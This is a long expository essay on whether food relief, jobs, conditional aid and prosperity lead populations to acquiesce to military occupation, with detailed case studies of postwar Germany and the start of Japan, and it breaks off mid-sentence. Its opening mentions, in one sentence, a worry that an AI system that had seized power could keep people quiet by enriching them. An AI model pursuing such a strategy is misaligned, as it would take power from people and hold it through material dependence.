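# Material reconstruction and prosperity as a basis for acquiescence to occupation

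## What acquiescence to occupation means and how material aid could produce it

Military occupation is the control of a territory by the armed forces of an outside power. Occupiers need the people they rule to go to work, follow orders and leave the soldiers alone, and many have tried to secure this partly by shipping in food, repairing railways and power stations, creating jobs and encouraging growth. The United States did so in Germany and Japan after 1945, and again in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. These occupations met very different receptions, and scholars disagree about how much the material benefits explain the difference. The answer also bears on a newer worry that an AI system that had taken power could keep people quiet by making them rich.

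### Occupation, and the ways of living under it

Under the usual legal test, Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a territory is occupied when a hostile army actually holds authority there. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, the Geneva Conventions apply even where the occupation meets no armed resistance. So in law, a population's lack of resistance does not count as consent. Stirk, in *Military Government as a System of Rule*, calls this a basic weakness of military governments, since the Hague Regulations acknowledge the occupier's authority but not its legitimacy.

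Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* (2004), a study of why occupations succeed or fail, defines occupation more narrowly, as temporary control by a power that claims no permanent sovereignty and intends from the start to return the territory. This excludes annexations and colonies, such as Japan's rule over Taiwan and Korea. A wider definition, control by an outside power that the people did not choose, is more useful for judging how far prosperity can produce acquiescence. Whether the occupier plans to leave still matters, because a temporary ruler asks people to be patient, while a permanent one asks them to give up governing themselves. Aid that is enough to win acquiescence to the first may not be enough for the second.

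Acquiescence to occupation means not resisting it, whatever one thinks of the occupier. A tram driver in an occupied town acquiesces if he loathes the garrison but drives his route, keeps the curfew and says nothing because he has two children and a ration card. Support means approving of a ruler or actively helping it, as when a grocer warns a patrol of an ambush because she wants the occupier to win. A schoolteacher believes the administration is legitimate if she pays its new property tax because she thinks it has a right to collect it, even though no inspector ever comes to her street. She can believe this while disliking most of what the administration does. On an ordinary day, an occupying officer could not tell these three people apart.

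Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes the motives that can lie behind the same act of obedience. A person who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate obeys only under coercion. If she trusts it to keep its promises and deliver services, she obeys provided that it makes free-riders obey too. If she also thinks it legitimate, she obeys without coercion or assurance that others will obey. These motives matter partly because of expense, since an occupier needs a garrison to rule people who obey only under coercion but not those who think it legitimate. An occupier can manage with acquiescence alone, but needs it from nearly everyone. Edelstein points out that even a small nationalist minority can push the costs beyond what the occupier will bear.

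### Five routes from benefits to quiet

Hunger is the simplest case. People who cannot feed their children may join a crowd outside a ration office, or loot a train, without holding any view on who should govern. Relief, meaning the food, fuel and medicine that keep people alive, removes that pressure. If aid works like this, riots and hunger strikes among the worst fed should decline within days or weeks of the first deliveries. Relief should have little effect on a well-organised underground. When the shipments stop, trouble should return about as fast as the stocks run down. *Public policies for peace* (Esposito and Wright, 2025), a review of research on violence and public policy, gives some support to this idea, since it reports that income losses and harvest failures can set off wider unrest and that cushioning people against them may calm it.

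Food aid in civil wars has a much worse record. In *The impact of development aid on organised violence*, Zürcher (2020) found five studies of humanitarian and food aid that met his standards, and all five reported that it increased violence. The most likely reasons are that armed groups steal or tax the food, or fight over the places where it arrives. These risks are much smaller when an occupier has disarmed the country and runs the rationing itself, so the five studies are weak evidence about relief there.

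Jobs are supposed to work through opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by resisting. Suppose an armed group pays a recruit *r*, he values the cause at *c*, and he counts the danger as a loss of *k*. Joining would cost him a legal wage of *w*. He joins if

*r* + *c* − *k* > *w*.

With *r* = 150, *c* = 50 and *k* = 40, the left side comes to 160. He joins if his job pays 100 and stays at home if it pays 200. His cousin, who values the cause at 1,000, joins either way. So a jobs programme should dissuade waverers, mostly young men who might otherwise fight for pay, but not the committed. The effect should appear over months, as hiring proceeds. If the jobs end, the waverers can be recruited again, and their view of the occupier will not have improved.

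There is decent evidence for this in farming regions. Esposito and Wright cite work on Colombia in which higher coffee prices reduced conflict where farmers grow coffee, while higher oil prices increased it where companies pump oil. Coffee growing employs many people, whereas oil production employs few and leaves a great deal to steal. They also cite a study of Africa in which higher crop prices cut the probability of conflict by about 15 per cent in food-producing areas. But *Do Working Men Rebel?*, by Berman, Callen and colleagues, tested the jobs prediction during insurgencies in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, and Zürcher reports that it found no significant link between unemployment and the rate of insurgent attacks that kill civilians. Part of the explanation may lie in the size of *c*. Esposito and Wright describe Elisabeth Wood's research on the civil war in El Salvador, where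 insurgents took pride and moral satisfaction in acting against injustice, which a wage does not easily outweigh.

An occupier can also offer conditional aid, such as a clinic or a well, which continues only while the recipients cooperate. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2008), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a model of insurgency around one such trade, in which civilians receive services in return for information about rebels. Attacks should fall soon after people come to believe that the occupier will keep its word, because soldiers can then arrest the fighters whom civilians identify. The civilians' opinion of the occupier need not improve. When the aid ends, the tips should stop, though the arrested fighters stay in prison.

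The weakness of this argument is that occupiers may not attach the conditions in practice. Berman and colleagues quote the US Army's counterinsurgency manual, which instructs officers to make sure that noncompliance has "an economic price". They also cite a 2010 survey in Afghanistan in which 61 per cent of 210 officers and officials said they would halt a project if local people gave more support to the insurgents. Zürcher is sceptical, citing a set of 44 interviews with civilian and military aid officials that turned up no project that had been withdrawn.

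In a more hopeful account, people come to accept the occupier because it governs well. The sociologist Michael Hechter argued in a Mershon Center talk, *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), that alien rule can become legitimate to the extent that it is fair in its procedures and effective, with a growing economy and plenty of the public goods that people want. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues wrote in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (2016) that little empirical evidence supported the common belief that such rulers lack legitimacy. This kind of legitimacy should take years to build, since people have to see the rulers perform more than once. It should extend to people who never received a parcel or a job from the occupier, but not to any group that thinks it has been cheated. This is also the only one of the routes by which acceptance should outlast a bad year.

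Levi doubts that goods alone can do this. She considers legitimacy that rests only on goods and services "arguably" no legitimacy at all, because it lacks any principle that ruler and ruled share. She also describes research in which trust depended more on people's expectations than on the quality of services, so that badly served villagers often trusted their government more than better-served people did. If that holds under occupation, rising prosperity might raise people's expectations of the occupier faster than it improves their opinion of it.

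Aid can also produce acquiescence through dependence. A family that gets its wages, electricity and travel permit from the occupier can see, without being threatened, that it could lose them if a son were arrested. This differs from the jobs route, where any wage will do, including one from a private firm across the border, because here acquiescence depends on the occupier's power to cut people off. The effect should grow as other ways of making a living disappear, and be strongest among those with most to lose, including local officials. But the threat works only until it is carried out, since a family that has already lost the wage and the permit has less reason to be careful. The form of the aid also matters, because some aid, such as a road, is hard to take back once built. VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, reports that small projects which lose their value when violence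 returns, such as paying for government teachers in schools, tend to reduce violence, while roads and other major infrastructure do not.

### When the benefits stop

In January 2025 the US government halted nearly all its foreign aid at once, for reasons unconnected with unrest in the receiving countries. The United States was not occupying those countries, so the parallel with an occupier is loose, but few other events show so clearly what happens when benefits stop. Graham (2026), in *Aid shocks and political conflict*, compared aid-dependent areas with other areas in 19 conflict-affected countries and found that the disruption raised the number of violent events by 40 per cent in a typical dependent area. Rohner, Sunde and colleagues (2026), in *Aiding peace or conflict?*, also found an immediate rise, of 12.3 per cent in the regions of Africa that had relied most on the aid, according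 to Harris Public Policy's summary, *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026). Protests and riots increased first, and the effect on battles grew later.

That order roughly fits the idea that lost relief brings crowds out at once, while lost jobs increase recruitment more slowly. Graham suggests that armed groups may instead have taken the loss of aid as a sign that the government was temporarily weak, and attacked while they had the chance. The effect he found faded after about six months, by which time most projects had restarted.

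Conflict after an aid cut does not show that the aid had been keeping the peace. Bitzer, Dannemann and Gören (2025), in *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics*, found that new World Bank projects in Africa led to more conflict nearby, above all protests and riots, for at least five years. Both giving aid and withdrawing it can apparently cause conflict, perhaps because new money gives people something to quarrel over and a sudden cut removes something they had come to rely on. An occupier that starts paying may therefore be unable to stop safely, even if the payments never bought much acquiescence.

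### Why the question is hard to test

People usually direct aid to places where they expect violence, so comparing levels of violence between places can make effective aid look harmful. Suppose a province has two districts of equal population, with 100 attacks a month in the hills and 20 on the coast. The occupier spends its whole repair budget in the hills, which reduces attacks there to 80, while the coast stays at 20. An analyst who then compares the two districts finds four times as many attacks in the one that received aid and wrongly concludes that aid feeds the insurgency. If he had compared the changes instead, he would have seen that monthly attacks fell by 20 in the hills and stayed the same on the coast.

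Comparing changes can also mislead. Suppose the hills normally have 80 attacks a month, and the money went there because of an unusually violent month with 100. Attacks would have fallen back to 80 without the programme, so the same calculation would make an ineffective programme appear to have prevented 20 attacks.

Researchers therefore look for benefits that rise or fall for reasons unrelated to local unrest. One study in Zürcher's review used the American wheat harvest, because the US government buys surplus wheat and ships it abroad as food aid the following year. It found that the aid lengthened civil wars but did not start them. Overall, the review's findings are discouraging for the idea that aid brings peace. Of its 34 cases, 14 showed aid increasing violence, 7 showed it reducing violence, 8 showed no effect, and 5 showed effects that varied with circumstances. But most of the cases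 came from Iraq and Afghanistan, and almost all concerned places where insurgents could sabotage or tax the projects, so the review offers little evidence about a defeated country with no insurgency.

The effect of aid is hard to isolate in a newly occupied country because defeat and fear also keep people at home, and both are strongest just when the first relief arrives. People might stay quiet whether or not anyone fed them. Their silence also does not prove consent. Levi, drawing on the work of Timur Kuran, notes that a regime's standing becomes apparent only when people are overturning it. Opinion polls help somewhat, if people answer an occupier's pollster honestly. But even honest answers describe the population at large rather than the few who carry out attacks, and Zürcher warns that warmer feelings towards a government need not reduce violence.

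### Whether prosperity buys acceptance or only accompanies it

Common sense supports the view that prosperity leads people to accept an occupation, and so does the better evidence on crop prices. The view underlies the military doctrine of "hearts and minds", which holds that services and aid win a population's cooperation against insurgents. Most people under any government are busy with their own affairs, and a ruler who lets those affairs go well gives them little cause to risk their lives resisting, even if they never come to love the occupier. On this view, when aid fails, it is usually because it was stolen, badly chosen or handed out without conditions.

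Sceptics reply that the calm generally has other causes and that prosperity only coincides with it. Edelstein, after comparing 24 occupations, calls resources necessary but not sufficient, and gives more weight to a shared enemy, a felt need for help and a believable promise to leave. Hazelton, in *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy*, doubts that political reforms reduce violence in counterinsurgency wars at all. Calm may also bring prosperity, since builders and lenders prefer safe places. Zürcher makes a similar objection to the studies that credit conditional aid. If the money goes only to villages that the government already controls, that control may explain the calm.

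The order of events can sometimes show whether material benefits caused acquiescence or only accompanied it. If they caused it, acquiescence should begin after the benefits arrive, be strongest where they are largest and weaken when they lapse. If they only accompanied it, people should already have been acquiescent while they were poor. A boom cannot explain why a population stayed peaceful through a winter of near-starvation two years earlier, although it may explain why the population remained peaceful afterwards.

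## Germany, 1945–1949: hunger, currency reform and the Marshall Plan

Germany went through hunger and then a boom. It surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the victors divided it into American, British, French and Soviet zones. They also split Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, four ways. For three years most people in the towns went short of food. Then, in June 1948, shops in the three western zones filled within days and living standards began to climb. Organised resistance was slight throughout. The Werwolf, a guerrilla force that the Nazis had set up in 1944, murdered the American-installed mayor of Aachen, but it petered out within months of the surrender, and German attacks killed hardly any Western soldiers after that. The American garrison shrank from about 1.6 million troops in May 1945 to fewer than 200,000 by the end of 1947.

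Prosperity therefore cannot have started the quiet, though relief might have helped by heading off something worse.

### Relief without reconstruction

American policy at first allowed relief but not reconstruction aid. JCS 1067, the directive that governed the American zone from the spring of 1945, forbade the military government to take steps towards Germany's economic rehabilitation. It allowed enough imports to prevent disease and unrest that would endanger the troops. In March 1946 the Allies agreed on a plan to hold German industry to roughly half its 1938 output. The Americans wanted to keep Germany poor and hoped that a minimum of food would be enough to prevent unrest.

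In the winter of 1945–46 the official ration for an ordinary adult in the American zone was 1,550 calories a day, well below the 2,000 Allied planners had aimed for. It fell to about 1,275 on 1 April 1946 and dropped further that spring. General Lucius Clay, the deputy military governor, warned Washington that Germans would not choose democracy on 1,000 calories if they could have communism on 1,500.

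From July 1946, Congress paid for much of the imported food through GARIOA (Government Aid and Relief in Occupied Areas), a fund that the US Army administered. By 1950 GARIOA had supplied western Germany with about $1.6 billion of goods, mainly food, which was somewhat more than the roughly $1.4 billion the country later received under the better-known Marshall Plan.

The worst came in the winter of 1946–47, when severe cold froze the canals and crippled the railways. In the Ruhr, the coal and steel district in the British zone, rations in some towns fell below 1,000 calories a day that spring. Strikes and hunger marches spread from late March, and on 3 April 1947 about 300,000 miners stopped work for a day. The trade unions kept the protests short and orderly. Marchers wanted food, and many also wanted public ownership of the mines, but they did not take up arms. Hunger could be expected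 to cause this kind of unrest, which came when rations were lowest.

In July 1947 Washington replaced JCS 1067 with a directive that treated a productive Germany as necessary to Europe's recovery. The protests may have contributed to the change, but it would probably have come anyway, because American taxpayers were feeding a country that could not export enough to buy its own food, and relations with the Soviet Union were collapsing.

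### How far to trust the polls

The best evidence of what Germans thought of these events comes from the surveys of the Office of Military Government, United States (OMGUS). Its staff carried out 72 major polls between October 1945 and September 1949, in the American zone, West Berlin and later Bremen. The original punchcards have disappeared, but *Public opinion in occupied Germany* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) summarises all 194 reports that the pollsters wrote from them.

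Food rationing gave the pollsters an unusually good sample. Nearly everyone needed a ration card, so the card files were an almost complete list of residents, and the staff drew every *n*th name. The first eight polls reached only 331 to 466 people each, but by April 1947 the staff were interviewing about 3,000 people in 241 communities. The larger sample reduced the margin of sampling error on a result of 70 per cent from four or five points in either direction to about two.

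The more serious worry is that people may not have answered candidly. Interviewers promised anonymity but told people that the military government was behind the survey. Hardly anyone refused to take part, which Frederick Williams, the first head of the survey unit, attributed to the occupiers' authority and prestige. That authority may also have made people give polite answers. In November 1948 the staff tested this in West Berlin by sending out two sets of interviewers with the same questions, one on behalf of the military government and the other on behalf of a "German public opinion institute". The answers differed significantly on a third of the questions, by an average of 11 points and at most 17. The differences were largest on questions about American prestige, for which Leo Crespi, by then the unit's chief, suggested a safety margin of ten points.

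This is only partly reassuring, because the test took place during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, when people had good reason to like the Americans regardless of who was asking. In 1946, a Bavarian with a Nazi past to explain had more reason to be careful when answering.

Crespi's margin affects how to read the best-known result, in which an average of 30 per cent of respondents regarded the occupation as a national humiliation and 62 per cent did not. If ten points of the 62 came from politeness, the true split was about 40 to 52. A later trend report, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)*, gives roughly 35 and 55 per cent, and the same correction makes the two sides equal. So at least half of the population probably did not feel humiliated, but the two-to-one majority may not have been real. The date of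 these answers matters more here, because they come from the hungry years, before the Americans had offered any substantial reconstruction aid.

People put up with the Americans even though they expected them to stay for years. In April 1946, two-thirds of those willing to guess thought the occupation would last at least ten years or "many years". Six months later, pollsters asked 188 community leaders the same question. Three-quarters expected at least another decade, and 76 per cent thought the American occupation ought to last as long as they had predicted.

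### Hungry, but not at the Americans' expense

In March 1946, 61 per cent of people in the American zone said they were not getting enough food to work efficiently. After the April ration cut the figure rose to 72 per cent, and in Berlin that May it was 88 per cent. Half of the English said the same in March 1946, so the answer does not by itself mean starvation. Two-thirds of respondents in the zone had lost weight since January, typically four or five kilograms. Farms and gardens made a great difference. In June 1947 half of country people said they had enough food to work well, but only 9 per cent of townspeople did, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Attitudes toward the Food Situation (1946–47)*.

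Few of the hungry blamed the Americans. When interviewers asked in May 1946 why rations had fallen, the most common answer was a shortage of food in Germany or the world. By July 1947 it was overcrowding, which 44 per cent attributed to displaced persons, evacuees and similar groups, and another 26 per cent mentioned the black market. Eastern European countries had expelled millions of Germans, who were arriving in the western zones, and residents directed much of their anger at them. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)* records that most people also thought the rationing fair, although the share fell from 93 per cent in late 1945 to 64 per cent in January 1948. This fits Hechter's claim that fair procedures help to make alien rule acceptable, and suggests that they can do so even when there is little to distribute.

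People also compared themselves with other Germans. In May 1946, 41 per cent of respondents in the American zone believed that their own zone had the largest rations, and fewer than one in 200 thought that it had the smallest. A year later, 41 per cent named the Soviet zone as the worst fed and 28 per cent the French. An occupier can evidently look generous despite providing poor rations if a neighbouring occupier provides even less. Comparisons with the past were much less favourable to the occupiers. *For the Hungry Have No Past* (2012), a study of the debates over German hunger, notes how often occupation officials complained of hearing that things, particularly the food, had been better under Hitler.

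The Americans escaped much of the blame, but they also got little credit for the relief. They announced that they were providing a fifth of the zone's food. In July 1946, 73 per cent of respondents believed this, but by June 1947 only 49 per cent did. Disbelief was most common in the big cities, where people were hungriest. By April 1949, when most people were eating far better, 61 per cent thought that America was supplying half or more of all the rationed food in western Germany. The two questions are not quite the same, but people seem to have begun crediting the Americans only once food was plentiful.

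### Falling approval without rising resistance

The pollsters repeatedly asked whether the Americans had furthered or hindered the reconstruction of Germany. Merritt and Merritt give these results for the American zone:

| Date | Said the US had furthered reconstruction | Material conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 70% | Low rations, little industry |
| September 1946 | 44% | Five months after the ration cut |
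| November 1947 | 39% | Food still the chief worry |
| January 1948 | 55% | Marshall Plan announced, no goods yet |
| August 1948 | 63% | Two months after the currency reform |

The starting figure of 70 per cent is probably too high. American servicemen conducted the interviews in October and November 1945, and Germans took over afterwards, so some of the decline may have occurred only because people found it easier to complain to a fellow German. Still, the fall of 26 points is larger than the widest gap found in the test of sponsorship. Germans also had grievances besides hunger. Satisfaction with denazification, the American programme for removing former Nazis from important posts, fell from 57 to 34 per cent during 1946.

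The recovery in January 1948 is harder to square with a material explanation. Living standards had not improved; 57 per cent of respondents said that month that they were worse off than a year earlier, and food was a bigger worry than it had been in 1945. Congress did not pass the Marshall Plan until April. The pollsters thought that the plan might nevertheless account for the rise, and if so, a promise of aid did the work before the aid arrived. (The breakdown of talks with the Soviet Union in December 1947 could have had the same effect.)

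At the bottom of the slump shown in the table, approval of what the Americans were doing for the economy had fallen by about 30 points in two years. Their garrison had shrunk by nearly nine-tenths over the same period, and there was still no insurgency. Germans' lack of resistance was therefore not due to a belief that the occupation was making them better off. Defeat had been total, many of the men who might have fought were dead or in prison camps, and fear of the Soviet Union gave people a reason to want the Americans nearby. The polls can show how prosperity affected opinion, but they cannot separate these causes of acquiescence, because resistance stayed close to zero throughout and nothing can correlate with an outcome that never changes.

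### The currency reform

The boom began with a currency reform. The Nazi government had financed the war largely by printing Reichsmarks while it held prices down by law, and the occupiers kept the price controls. By 1946 there was about ten times as much currency in circulation as before the war and very little to buy. A farmer who sold his eggs at the legal price would have got money he could not spend, so he ate them, hid them or swapped them for goods such as boots. Factories also hoarded their stock. Part of the shortage was therefore artificial, because goods existed but nobody had a reason to sell them.

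On 20 June 1948 the three Western powers replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. Each person received 40 new marks at once and 20 more later, while savings lost at least nine-tenths of their face value. Ludwig Erhard, the German official in charge of the economy in the British and American zones, lifted many price controls at the same time. Money was now scarce and worth having, so traders put the goods they had been hiding in their shop windows.

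The change showed in polls within weeks. In April, 54 per cent of people in the American zone had named food among their greatest worries. That share fell to 19 per cent in July and 10 per cent by early 1949. The share naming clothes and shoes fell from 40 to 1 per cent over the same period. The share who called their local black market a serious problem dropped from 48 to 16 per cent in a single month. Nine in ten thought the reform had been necessary.

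Not everyone was pleased with the currency reform. More than a third of respondents complained that it treated small savers more harshly than the rich. Firms that now had to pay wages in real money laid people off, and by August 1948, 59 per cent of respondents were worried about how they would make a living. Prices also rose. On 12 November 1948, five months after the shops had filled, about nine million workers in the British and American zones stopped work for a day, mainly in protest at Erhard's economic policy. It was the largest strike of the occupation. In Bavaria 9 per cent of adults said they had joined in, though 64 per cent disapproved, mostly because they thought such stoppages useless. The dispute was a normal one over wages and prices, which people can pursue more easily once they are no longer hungry.

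By July 1949, 48 per cent of people in the American zone said they were better off than a year before, and 17 per cent said they were worse off. If prosperity makes people content with foreign rule, support for ending the occupation should have fallen. Pollsters asked three times about a Soviet proposal that all four powers withdraw. In the American zone, 39 per cent favoured it in August 1948, 34 per cent in November and 43 per cent in June 1949. Between the last two polls the blockade of Berlin ended, and the share who mentioned Soviet aggression or a communist coup as a danger of withdrawal fell from 24 to 16 per cent. On this evidence, the wish to keep the Americans followed the sense of danger more closely than the standard of living. The question is a poor measure of that wish, though, since many people distrusted the proposal only because it was Soviet.

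One result points the other way. Among people who believed that the Americans had *hindered* reconstruction, 58 per cent wanted the occupiers out in August 1948, compared with 39 per cent of all respondents. Perhaps a bad economic record made people want the occupiers gone, or perhaps people who already disliked the Americans gave them no credit for anything.

### The Marshall Plan

George Marshall, the American secretary of state, proposed his programme for Europe's recovery in June 1947, and Congress enacted it in April 1948. Over about four years the United States gave roughly $13 billion, mostly as grants of food, fuel, raw materials and machinery, to sixteen countries and western Germany. The aid averaged some 2 to 2.5 per cent of the recipients' national income a year. Western Germany received $1.4 billion, or less than $30 a head, while Britain and France each received more than $60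 a head.

Sums of this size cannot have produced the boom directly. If a country received aid worth 2.5 per cent of its income, put all of it into new investment and earned a generous return of 20 per cent a year, its growth would rise by half a percentage point (0.025 × 0.20). Western Germany was soon growing many times faster than that. DeLong and Eichengreen (1991), in *The Marshall Plan*, concluded that the programme was too small to have sped up recovery much by financing investment or repairing infrastructure. They thought it mattered mainly because of its conditions, which pushed governments towards balanced budgets, freer prices and open trade. Alan Milward had already argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984) that recovery was under way before the aid began. The historian Werner Abelshauser dates Germany's upturn to 1947, when engineers got the railways moving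 again, and points out that few Marshall goods arrived before the end of 1948.

Other historians give the plan more credit. Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim found that cotton imports were vital to the German textile industry, and that mills were willing to use up their reserves in the summer of 1948 because they expected more cotton. If so, the promise of aid affected factories much as it seems to have affected public opinion a few months earlier.

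Germans heard about the Marshall Plan quickly and liked it. By March 1948, 69 per cent of people in the American zone knew of it; of these, 75 per cent were in favour and 85 per cent expected it to improve living conditions. Most also saw American self-interest in it. Asked in March to choose among possible motives, 80 per cent of those who knew of the plan picked the wish to stop Western Europe turning communist, 44 per cent a sincere desire to help and 25 per cent the dumping of surplus goods. Belief in American sincerity rose to 51 per cent by September. In August 1949, 84 per cent thought the aid good for western Germany, though only 17 per cent expected the United States to let the Germans decide how to allocate the money and materials. Another 29 per cent thought the United States would use the plan to influence German politics and business.

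People can welcome an occupier's aid without thinking that the occupier is kind. Better-off Germans were more likely than poorer ones to see materialistic motives behind the Marshall Plan, and also more likely to approve of it. The March 1948 report found that people who believed the Americans were sincere tended to be more confident that the plan would be carried out, although self-interested aid might be expected to reassure people more than charity, because the giver has its own reason to continue. In line with that expectation, only about 3 or 4 per cent of respondents thought that the United States would cut Europe off altogether, but 53 per cent thought that the aid would not be enough.

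When the pollsters asked in August 1949 why the economy had improved, people volunteered the currency reform most often and foreign aid second. That ranking seems about right as economics, but it fits slightly awkwardly with the idea that occupiers can win goodwill with gifts. The currency reform did more for German living standards than anything else the Western powers did, and it was hardly a gift.

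The Marshall Plan is a weak test of whether aid wins acceptance of an occupation. Nearly all recipients were sovereign countries; only western Germany and Austria had occupation governments. France received about twice as much per head as Germany and still had violent coal strikes in the autumn of 1948. In Germany, the aid came three years into a peaceful occupation, at almost the same time as the new currency, the Berlin crisis and the preparations for the West German state founded in 1949. Any of these could explain a change in attitudes between 1947 and 1949.

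### Security, freedom and the blockade of Berlin

OMGUS interviewers asked people in the American zone to choose between a government that offered "economic security and the possibility of a good income" and one that guaranteed free elections, free speech, a free press and religious freedom. From February 1947 to January 1949, about six in ten chose economic security, and about three in ten chose the freedoms. Nearly a third said they would give up certain rights if the state promised economic security. Of those, about half would have given up voting for the party of their choice, but only a tenth would have given up the right to speak freely.

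Taken at face value, this preference strongly supports the view that most people will accept unfree rule if it makes them comfortable. It had barely changed six months after the currency reform, so it was not a passing effect of hunger. But the question was hypothetical, and people who had lived through two ruinous inflations and a dictatorship could reasonably think that the freedoms would not last without economic security.

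West Berliners had something closer to a real choice. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors, and the Western powers began to supply more than two million people by air. The Soviet authorities offered to feed West Berliners from Soviet stocks. When asked about this in July, 92 per cent said that the Americans must continue the airlift regardless. Some of them did not believe that the Soviets could feed the whole city, and 40 per cent said that the Russians did not keep their word. By October over half of the households polled had no heating fuel at home, and a third had neither candles nor lamps for the hours without electricity. Only a small minority of West Berliners ever registered for Soviet rations.

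Food was what Berliners most needed, but the Soviet offer failed, partly because they did not trust the promise. The airlift's success in delivering supplies evidently raised morale, but it did not decide which side people were on. In July only 45 per cent thought that the airlift could keep the city alive through the winter, but 98 per cent already thought the Western powers were right to stay. A plurality, 43 per cent, even believed that the Americans cared more about their own power than about the welfare of Berliners. By October, confidence in the airlift had reached 89 per cent, and the share who would have left the city if they could had fallen from 43 to 30 per cent.

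The blockade also changed how Berliners answered the question about security and freedom. Before it, about six in ten had preferred economic security. (The summary in *Public opinion in occupied Germany* has "freedom" here, but it describes a later majority for freedom as a change, so this must be a slip.) In November 1948, when Berliners were cold and short of money, 54 per cent chose the freedoms. In the American zone, where life was getting easier, the majority for security held. People seem to have valued political freedom more when they were in obvious danger of losing it. Some Berliners may also have been telling the military government what it wanted to hear, since the city depended on its aeroplanes.

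### The Soviet zone

The Soviet Union, by contrast, dismantled factories in its zone, perhaps 30 per cent of the zone's industrial capacity, and shipped them east. It then took goods from current production for years. By common estimates, reparations and occupation costs together consumed nearly half of the zone's output in 1946 and still more than a tenth in the early 1950s. The zone received no Marshall aid. In 1949 it became the German Democratic Republic, with its own government, but Soviet troops stayed and the Soviet Union kept final authority.

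East Germany revolted in June 1953, after the government ordered workers to produce about 10 per cent more for the same pay. Building workers in East Berlin walked out on 16 June, and the next day strikes and demonstrations broke out in hundreds of places, with perhaps a million people taking part. Their demands soon extended from work quotas to free elections and the release of political prisoners. Soviet tanks put down the uprising, and at least 55 people died.

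The timing of the 1953 revolt suggests that extraction alone did not cause it, even though the Soviet Union took resources from its zone while the Western occupiers gave aid and faced no revolt. Extraction was heaviest in 1946, when the Soviet zone was quiet. By 1953 the burden was much lighter and people were eating better than they had just after the war, although food had become scarcer again over the previous winter. If poverty had been enough to cause a revolt, it should have come seven years earlier. The demand for more work at the same pay is a better explanation, since it was a sudden loss that fell on people who worked side by side and could walk out together.

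East and West also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of living standards. Soviet soldiers had raped German women on a huge scale in 1945. The communist government seized businesses, pressed farmers into collectives, harassed the churches and imprisoned its opponents. Stalin died in March 1953, and on 11 June the government publicly admitted mistakes and made concessions to farmers and shopkeepers but not to workers, which made it look both unjust and weak. West Berlin, with its full shops and American radio station, was a short train ride away, so Western prosperity may have unsettled the East more than Eastern poverty did on its own. There are no OMGUS polls from the Soviet zone to help separate these causes.

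*For the Hungry Have No Past* reports that the Soviets understood earlier than the Americans how rations could win German support, and that they gave priority to schoolchildren and works canteens. The same study describes the French zone as having the lowest rations and worst living conditions of the four, with a good deal of distrust between the French and the Germans. The French zone is more useful than the Soviet zone for comparison with the American one, because its occupier was also a Western power and did not impose communism. People in the French zone were hungrier than those in the American zone and liked their occupiers less, but they did not revolt either.

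After the rising, the East German government withdrew the higher work quotas and put more consumer goods in the shops, and the Soviet Union gave up further reparations from January 1954. The government also expanded its secret police, and everyone now knew that another rising would be met with tanks. There was no second rising on that scale until 1989, but because the concessions and threats came together, it is impossible to tell which of them worked.

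## Japan, 1945–1952: food relief, land reform and the reverse course

Japan, like Germany, submitted to occupation before its economy recovered, but the gap was longer. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August 1945, American troops began to land two weeks later, and the occupation lasted until 28 April 1952. General Douglas MacArthur ran it for all but the last year as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), a name also used for his headquarters. The economy did not boom until after the Korean War began in June 1950, nearly five years into the occupation. Until then the Japanese lived through hunger, severe inflation and an austerity programme without taking up arms against the occupiers.

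### Compliance before relief

In early October 1945 MacArthur told a visitor that he wanted full control within thirty days, before guerrilla bands could start operating in the mountains. No such bands appeared. SCAP had left the Japanese armed forces to disband themselves, and on 16 October MacArthur announced that about seven million men had laid down their weapons without a shot. According to *Winners in Peace* (Finn, 1992), any threat of armed resistance had gone by then. Some Americans were harmed, but in crimes rather than an insurgency. That December, for example, looters killed a private who had caught them in a warehouse. The record of such incidents is probably incomplete because SCAP censored the press. The two American armies in Japan began with about 230,000 troops each, and by the end of 1948 a single army of fewer than 120,000 remained.

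The Japanese were hungrier than the Germans when they disarmed. VoxEU reports that for most of the war ordinary consumers had a staple ration of about 1,160 calories a day, which caused malnutrition but not outright famine. *Hunger, Relief, and the Making of the U.S. Regime of Wheat*, a paper on American food in occupied Japan, puts rations at roughly 1,000 calories by the war's end. Japan had also lost Korea and Taiwan, which used to send it rice. Over six million soldiers and settlers were coming home and would need food, and the 1945 harvest was very poor. American planners had offered little help, and Washington instructed MacArthur to carry out sweeping reforms but take no responsibility for rehabilitating the economy.

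So neither relief nor reconstruction aid can have caused the initial compliance. One large benefit, the end of the bombing, did come in time. American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other cities, and anyone who thought of fighting on had to consider that the bombers might return. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi found that the destruction of Japanese cities turned later voters towards pacifism, while losses of soldiers turned them towards rearmament. This evidence concerns elections long after the war rather than the autumn of 1945, but it suggests that being bombed can put people off fighting even if nobody feeds them afterwards.

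The emperor was probably just as important. He told his subjects to accept the surrender, and the Americans kept him on the throne, which Edelstein thinks reduced opposition. Japanese ministries, police and village offices also kept working, so a clerk who obeyed SCAP was usually obeying the same superior as before the surrender.

### The food protests of 1946

By the spring of 1946 the ration system was failing in the cities. Tokyo residents were receiving about 775 calories a day through official channels, and rice on the black market cost fifteen times the official price. MITH's *Food May Day, 1946* reproduces a passage in which the historian John Dower traces the food protests to neighbourhood rallies where housewives complained about the government's food deliveries. One banner read "Feed us enough so that we can work". On 19 May, 250,000 people demonstrated around the Imperial Palace.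 Some, led by the Communist Tokuda Kyuichi, forced their way in and searched the kitchens for luxuries.

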